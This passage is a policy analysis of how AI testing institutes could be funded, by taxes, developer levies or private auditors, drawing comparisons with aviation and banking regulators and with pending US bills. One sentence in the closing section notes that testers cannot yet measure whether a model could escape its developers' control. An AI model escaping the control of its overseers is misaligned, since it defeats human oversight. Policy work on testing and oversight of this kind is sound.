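*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared how federal and state supervisors rated the same state-chartered banks under the same rules. The comparison was possible because the law requires the two to take turns examining many of these banks. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, and banks failed more often in states with more lenient supervisors. The paper attributed state supervisors' greater leniency to the weight they gave to the local economy and, to some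 extent, to their smaller resources. It found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

Most of this does not apply to EASA because its applicants have no other European certifier to go to. But a small group of airlines and training organisations can choose between EASA and a national authority, so an auditor looking for the kind of leniency found in banking should first examine how these organisations are overseen.

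Part of the banking result might hold even if banks could not leave their supervisor, because a lenient supervisor may let a bank grow, and a bigger bank pays higher fees. A manufacturer with more approved types also pays EASA more in annual fees, but those fees have to cover more work, so EASA gains little. The finding about resources applies more easily to aviation, since it fits what inquiries reported about the FAA's thinly staffed Boeing office.

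### The UK Civil Aviation Authority

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) is a third example within aviation, although the evidence here is descriptive rather than statistical. Charges on industry pay for most of its regulatory work, which covers airlines, airports, pilots and aircraft design. EASA certified designs for Britain until the end of 2020, when Britain left the EU system and the CAA took the work back.

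Unlike EASA, the CAA sets its own charges, which it publishes in schemes after consulting industry and the transport secretary. It should therefore have even less reason than EASA to fear losing a payer's fees, but its payers have more reason to worry about being overcharged.

The CAA charged much less than EASA to authorise foreign operators, but design certification is expensive to run for a single country. The authority needs most of the same specialists as EASA and has fewer projects to spread their salaries over, a problem EASA itself had in 2006.

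The loudest complaints about cost and bureaucracy have come from general aviation. In 2013, as part of its Red Tape Challenge, the British government asked private pilots and small aviation businesses which rules it should cut. Many described the CAA as expensive and heavy-handed. The authority set up a separate unit for general aviation the following year and promised lighter regulation.

The CAA changed course after private pilots, who pay it fees, complained. Their complaints had force because ministers had asked for them, and ministers could have put the same pressure on an authority funded by taxes. Critics of fees would expect a fee-funded authority to respond this way to its payers, but private pilots supply far less of the CAA's income than airlines and airports do, and they could not have taken their fees elsewhere.

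## Proposals to fund AI institutes through levies on developers

The American and British governments fund their AI institutes from general taxation, and neither institute has a certification authority's power to keep a product off the market. Several proposals would charge AI developers a levy. Some would spend the money on enlarging the public institute, and others on private auditors.

### What the institutes receive now

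The American institute is part of the Commerce Department and tests new AI models under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the institute's funding for the year at about $15 million, because the institute also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

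The UK AI Security Institute has a far larger budget than CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts CAISSI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times CAISSI's, but uses the $15 million figure for CAISSI. Both ratios imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year, compared with the $379 million budget of the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service.

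Public money has not protected CAISSI from politics. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that some attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of his former employer, the AI developer Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now also CAISSI's acting director. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

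Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that CAISSI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had cited a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. Critics fear that the government could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

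This evidence is about appointments, publication and reporting lines, and it does not show that anyone changed a test result. But AI developers pay CAISSI nothing, so fees cannot have caused anything the evidence describes.

The British institute is also funded by taxes and lacks regulatory powers, yet it seems to have more influence. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British testers found and none that CAISSI found. The comparison shows that institutes with the same kind of funding can differ greatly in influence. It can't show whether budget, staff or political backing matters most, because the two institutes differ in all three.

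### Proposals for a public regulator

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, wants to turn the American institute into an independent regulator that would license developers. Its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, suggests that the regulator "could be funded through fees from those regulated by it", as the FDA is, to align incentives and ensure prompt action. The proposal does not specify a fee rate or who would set it.

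The group's three licences do indicate who might pay. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations, data centres would need one if they can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, and companies would need one to build applications on a licensed model. A data centre at the lower limit for a licence would take 10^8 seconds, or about three years, to perform 10^25 operations. The rule would therefore cover many centres too small to train a leading model quickly, and the regulator could spread its fees over far more payers than the few frontier companies. In its British version, ControlAI describes the same licences but does not mention fees.

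The FDA's fees came with review deadlines, and some studies found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems. A proposal that adopts the FDA's fee model for the sake of "prompt regulatory action" would need to specify whether it also adopts the deadlines.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the centre could also charge fees to large frontier developers and to "independent verification organizations", private firms that the centre would license to audit developers. The draft counts a developer as large if its revenue exceeds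 $500 million a year.

Congress would still have to appropriate the $100 million after authorising it, as with the FAA's budget. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass because some companies and members of Congress opposed it. Much of the opposition was to a clause that would override state laws on AI development. The sponsors have since tried to pass the draft in pieces.

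One piece, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte, its sponsor, called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. According to Transformer, the figure was also low because a House rule limits such bills to a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million.

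The other piece is the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill includes a very narrow compulsory fee. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would have to register every year with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would charge them enough to cover the cost of running the register. If the register cost $2 million a year and ten developers shared it equally, each would pay $200,000. The fees could not pay for testing models, and the bill appropriates nothing for the centre.

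*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Proposals to pay private auditors

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on private auditors, whom developers would choose and pay. It has two size classes, both measured over the previous three years.

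| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework | The same, plus a licensed verifier that judges whether the framework is adequate |

The bill forbids developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result of the yearly audit. This sets A, the payment due only on approval, to zero in the earlier model of refusal. Auditors would still have the other financial motive, keeping the client, because a developer that dislikes a strict auditor can hire a different one the next year. American banks that changed supervisors received better ratings afterwards, and AI auditors would have the same reason to be lenient.

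The bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to the Under Secretary. But it requires verifiers to report at least every six months and to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for a developer to negotiate the wording before the government sees it. GAO would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

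Two other proposals would stop developers from choosing their auditors. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that AI companies pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate those who had worked with one company for some time. They cite Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, from which it also earned millions in consulting fees.

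The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would recruit the first members and provide the initial funding. No law would require companies to join, so their payments would be contributions rather than a levy, although the same formula could be used to set a levy.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. An opt-in fee on industry would pay for the audits. The memo favours private auditors partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss a commissioner, have made it harder for federal agencies to be neutral technical overseers. The events at CAISSI support that concern, but they also weaken the case for a federal clearinghouse, because a White House that can remove the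 head of a testing centre might also remove the head of a clearinghouse.

An opt-in fee has a second weakness. Suppose that five developers each pay the clearinghouse $20 million a year, and that a damning audit makes the developer concerned 10 percentage points more likely to leave. If the clearinghouse needs three years to adjust its spending, the expected loss is

0.10 × $20 million × 3 = $6 million.

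A compulsory levy would prevent the loss. The clearinghouse could not safely recover the money by charging the other four more, since they could leave too. The individual auditor would be better protected, because the clearinghouse decides who gets the next assignment.

| Proposal | Who would pay, and on what basis | Who would spend the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's US regulator | Firms it regulates, by fees of unstated size | The regulator | Campaign proposal |
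| Great American AI Act | Taxpayers, $100 million a year; developers and verifiers, by fees | CAISSI | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Taxpayers, $20 million a year | CAISSI | Committee approved it, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers, the cost of the register; audits separately | Commerce Department; private auditors | Introduced July 2026 |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | AI companies, 0.05 percent of capital spending on general-purpose AI | A non-profit, on private assessors | Published July 2025 |
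| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | A federal body, on private auditors | Published September 2026 |

### The EU's charge on large platforms

The nearest thing to an AI levy already in force is the supervisory fee that the European Commission charges very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 43 of the 2022 Digital Services Act created the fee. It works like a levy because a platform can owe it even if the Commission has no case open against that platform.

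The Commission estimates what supervision will cost and divides the total among the platforms, largely in proportion to their users. No company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income for the previous year, so a company with a net income of €20 billion owes at most €10 million. Koivula and Tlaie's plan uses the same percentage, but as a rate charged on investment rather than a cap based on profit. A company that makes a loss owes nothing, however many users it has, and the profitable companies make up the difference.

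Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, complained about this, while TikTok disputed how the Commission had estimated its users. Both went to court. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions for the two companies on a procedural ground. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in its decisions to individual companies, but the law required a delegated act, a type of general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court left the fees in place temporarily so that the Commission could correct the mistake, and it did not reject the principle of charging platforms for their supervision.

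An AI levy would face both problems. Developers often lose money for years while they train larger models, so a cap based on profit could exempt some of the companies that most need testing. The law will also have to define the levy's base or state clearly who may define it, because these companies can afford to litigate over a few million dollars.

### What 0.05 percent would raise

Koivula and Tlaie expected each of the biggest companies to contribute $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. To see what the same rate would raise from a bigger base, suppose four large technology companies together invest $740 billion in a year, divided as follows.

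| Company | Assumed investment in a year | Levy at 0.05 percent | Share of the total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million | 30% |
| Alphabet | $205 billion | $103 million | 28% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million | 23% |
| Meta | $145 billion | $73 million | 20% |
| **Total** | **$740 billion** | **$370 million** | **100%** |

A levy of $370 million would be 37 times CAISSI's appropriation and more than four times the British institute's budget. A rate of 0.0135 percent, or $135 for every million dollars invested, would be enough to raise the $100 million in the House draft.

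This calculation overstates what the plan would collect, because some of these companies' investment is not for AI. Amazon's, for example, also pays for warehouses. Koivula and Tlaie would count only spending related to general-purpose AI, so an accountant would have to decide how much of a data centre serves AI models and how much stores ordinary company files. EASA divides shared costs in a similar way, but it is dividing its own costs, whereas a company subject to the levy would pay less if it classified less of its spending as AI-related. If half of the spending qualified, the levy would raise $185 million.

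The list also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers whose models an institute would most want to test. They rent much of their computing from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which would pay the levy as owners of the hardware and could pass the cost on in their prices. OpenAI and Anthropic would then contribute only indirectly, which would give them less leverage over the institute. But the cloud companies are not neutral, because Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic.

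"AI-related development expenditures," as defined in the FRONTIER Act, would be a better base for the levy, although the Act uses the measure only to decide which companies count as large. It covers what a company spends on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whether or not the company owns the computers. A developer at the threshold for a very large company spends $10 billion over three years, so at 0.05 percent it would owe about $1.7 million a year. One at the lower threshold would owe about $167,000 a year. If cloud companies also paid on their hardware, the definition would need adjusting to avoid counting the same computing twice.

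Another drawback of a fixed rate is that income depends on the industry's investment instead of the institute's workload. In the example, Amazon's $110 million is more than double the highest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie foresaw, but the number of models worth testing need not have doubled. If investment fell by a third, the institute would lose a third of its money even if every existing model remained in use. The EU avoids this by estimating the cost first and then dividing it, and the FDA's formula works similarly. Both methods require someone to decide how much testing is enough, which Obernolte said nobody yet knew for CAISSI.

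### Auditors still need a supervisor

It matters a good deal whether the money goes to an institute or to private auditors. If Koivula and Tlaie's fund had $370 million for assessors while CAISSI stayed at $10 million, the assessors would have 37 times as much money as CAISSI. That is close to the imbalance at Boeing during the 737 MAX project, when the company's delegated organisation outnumbered the FAA staff overseeing it by 33 to one.

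The comparison is not exact, because Boeing's delegates worked for the company they were checking, while AI auditors would work for separate firms. But CAISSI also has to do its own research and testing, so only part of its staff could supervise auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to license verifiers, read their reports, settle disputes over what developers may redact, and revoke the licences of firms that fail. The bill appropriates no money for this work.

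The House draft would allow the centre to charge verifiers licence fees, which could pay for some of that supervision. But if there were only three or four verifiers, the centre would lose a third or a quarter of that income by revoking one licence. A yearly levy on developers would not shrink when a verifier lost its licence.

### How far the aviation comparison goes

AI companies have proposed testing systems that resemble certification to different degrees. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint under which CAISSI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's plan, identifies several conditions for effective testing that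 do not yet exist for AI, most of which EASA and the FAA can take for granted.

Aviation has more payers than frontier AI, where Khan counts roughly five developers. If they shared a levy equally, each would supply 20 percent of the institute's income, almost twice the share of the hypothetical large manufacturer at EASA. If the levy were compulsory, the institute would still have no direct financial reason to favour any of them. The greater danger is that five companies can easily agree on a common position and bargain over the levy together, as drug companies do with the FDA.

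An aircraft engineer can also look up most of the requirements for a wing in CS-25, but AI has no equivalent. Khan notes that testers have no agreed way to measure whether a model could escape its developers' control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Even tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons lack settled methods. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISSI would develop such measurements with the companies it will evaluate. This would make it partly dependent on industry, however it was funded.

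Without settled standards, much of an AI institute's work is research that no applicant has requested. EASA funds such research mainly from its EU subsidy. An AI institute that charged only for tests would have trouble paying to develop better ones, which is a reason to prefer a levy or an appropriation to a fee for each model. Hourly billing would be especially awkward because neither side could estimate how long a test should take.

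Access to the product differs even more. Corvane must show the authority its drawings because it cannot sell its aeroplane without a certificate. AI developers give CAISSI access to their models by agreement, and according to Transformer, neither the companies nor federal officials have any legal duty to act on what the centre finds. In September the president asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. A developer that dislikes a test report can therefore refuse access to its next model, which could hurt an institute more than losing a fee. A levy would not make access compulsory. Congress would have to require it, as it would under Anthropic's plan.

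A developer could also bypass the institute by releasing a model without waiting for the test, or by describing it as a minor update to one the institute has already seen. CAISI's tasks include testing foreign models, whose developers have not applied for a test and may publish the models for anyone to download. Under a fee system, nobody would pay for these tests. A levy on American companies could cover them, but those companies would then be paying for tests of their competitors' products.

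OpenAI's blueprint adds a deadline, after which a developer may release its model even if CAISSI has not finished testing it. Suppose the centre has two teams that each test one model at a time, a thorough test takes six weeks, and the deadline is eight weeks after submission. If three developers submit models on the same day, the teams finish the first two tests after six weeks, and one team then starts on the third model. Two weeks later, the third developer may release its model with only a third of the test done.

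A third team would have prevented this. A staff shortage at an aviation authority delays aircraft, so American manufacturers lobby for a bigger certification budget. But under a deadline of this kind, a shortage of testers does the developer no harm and may spare it an unwelcome result. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISSI's capacity allowed. OpenAI has nevertheless asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one developer has not acted on the incentive to keep it short of testers.

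The deadline also has a reasonable purpose. If testing were compulsory and the government shut down for six weeks, as it did in 2025, a rule without a deadline could block every new American model for reasons unrelated to safety. Funding the institute could spend during a shutdown would address the same concern without allowing untested models to be released.

AI institutes and aviation authorities both need scarce experts. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Burns came from Anthropic. The institute must compete with developers' salaries and manage the conflicts of interest that come with hiring their former staff, as EASA and the FAA do with engineers from manufacturers. The House draft would let the centre pay critical technical experts above the normal federal scale, which would help whether the money came from taxpayers or developers.

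### The case for a levy

Supporters of a levy can point to what Congress has provided. The centre has $10 million, the committee that wants to expand it could offer only $20 million, and the bill's sponsor considers that too little. If the institute could spend the levy directly, it would not have to compete with other programmes for money under the same ceiling. Levy revenue could also grow between budget cycles, which matters more for AI than for aviation because AI developers replace their models within months.

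Another argument for a levy is that it is fair, because the companies that build frontier models create the need for testing. Taxpayers would otherwise pay to check some of the most valuable companies in the world. At a rate as low as 0.0135 percent of the companies' investment, the levy would be too small to affect their plans. If the levy is compulsory and does not depend on test results, the institute has no immediate financial reason to be lenient.

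If Congress kept the power to appropriate the proceeds from a levy, the money could go unspent, as the EPA's engine fees did. A levy would not have kept Burns in his job or restored the centre's right to publish. Those protections would need separate rules on appointments and publication.

### The case for appropriations

The $100 million for an institute in the House draft is about 30 cents per US resident, so Congress can afford it without a new source of revenue. Britain already spends a similar amount of tax money on its institute, which has repeatedly found weaknesses in the leading American models.

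Much of the benefit of testing also goes to the public. Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons protect people who never use the model, and some depend on classified information that only the government holds, so it is hard to say what share a developer should pay for as a customer. The institutes' tasks are still changing, and a legislature that does not know how much testing it needs can revise an appropriation every year. A levy set too high in its first year would create pressure to spend the money, and industry would want a say in how it is spent.

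Funding the institute through appropriations would avoid giving five companies a formal claim on its attention. These companies already hold the models and most of the expertise, and under OpenAI's plan they would help write the tests. If they also supplied the budget, they could reasonably ask for performance goals in return, as drug companies did in 1992. Khan is also concerned that the cost of evaluations and audits could act as a toll on a start-up about to enter the frontier group. A levy with a high threshold would reduce that problem, and public funding would remove the institute's share of the cost.

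The record so far weakens this case. Congress could provide $100 million but has provided $10 million, and the executive branch, which would spend the money, has stopped the centre from publishing its results. Supporters have to argue that legislators will behave differently once they understand the risks better, or after a serious accident. Congress did put more effort into certification, but only after the 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people.

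The House draft would combine $100 million from taxpayers with fees from developers and verifiers. That could give the centre a stable base and some room to grow. It would also give the appropriations committees a reason to provide less than the authorised sum, because they could argue that industry could cover the rest. The law on drug fees guards against this by requiring a minimum appropriation, but the summary of the House draft includes no such condition.
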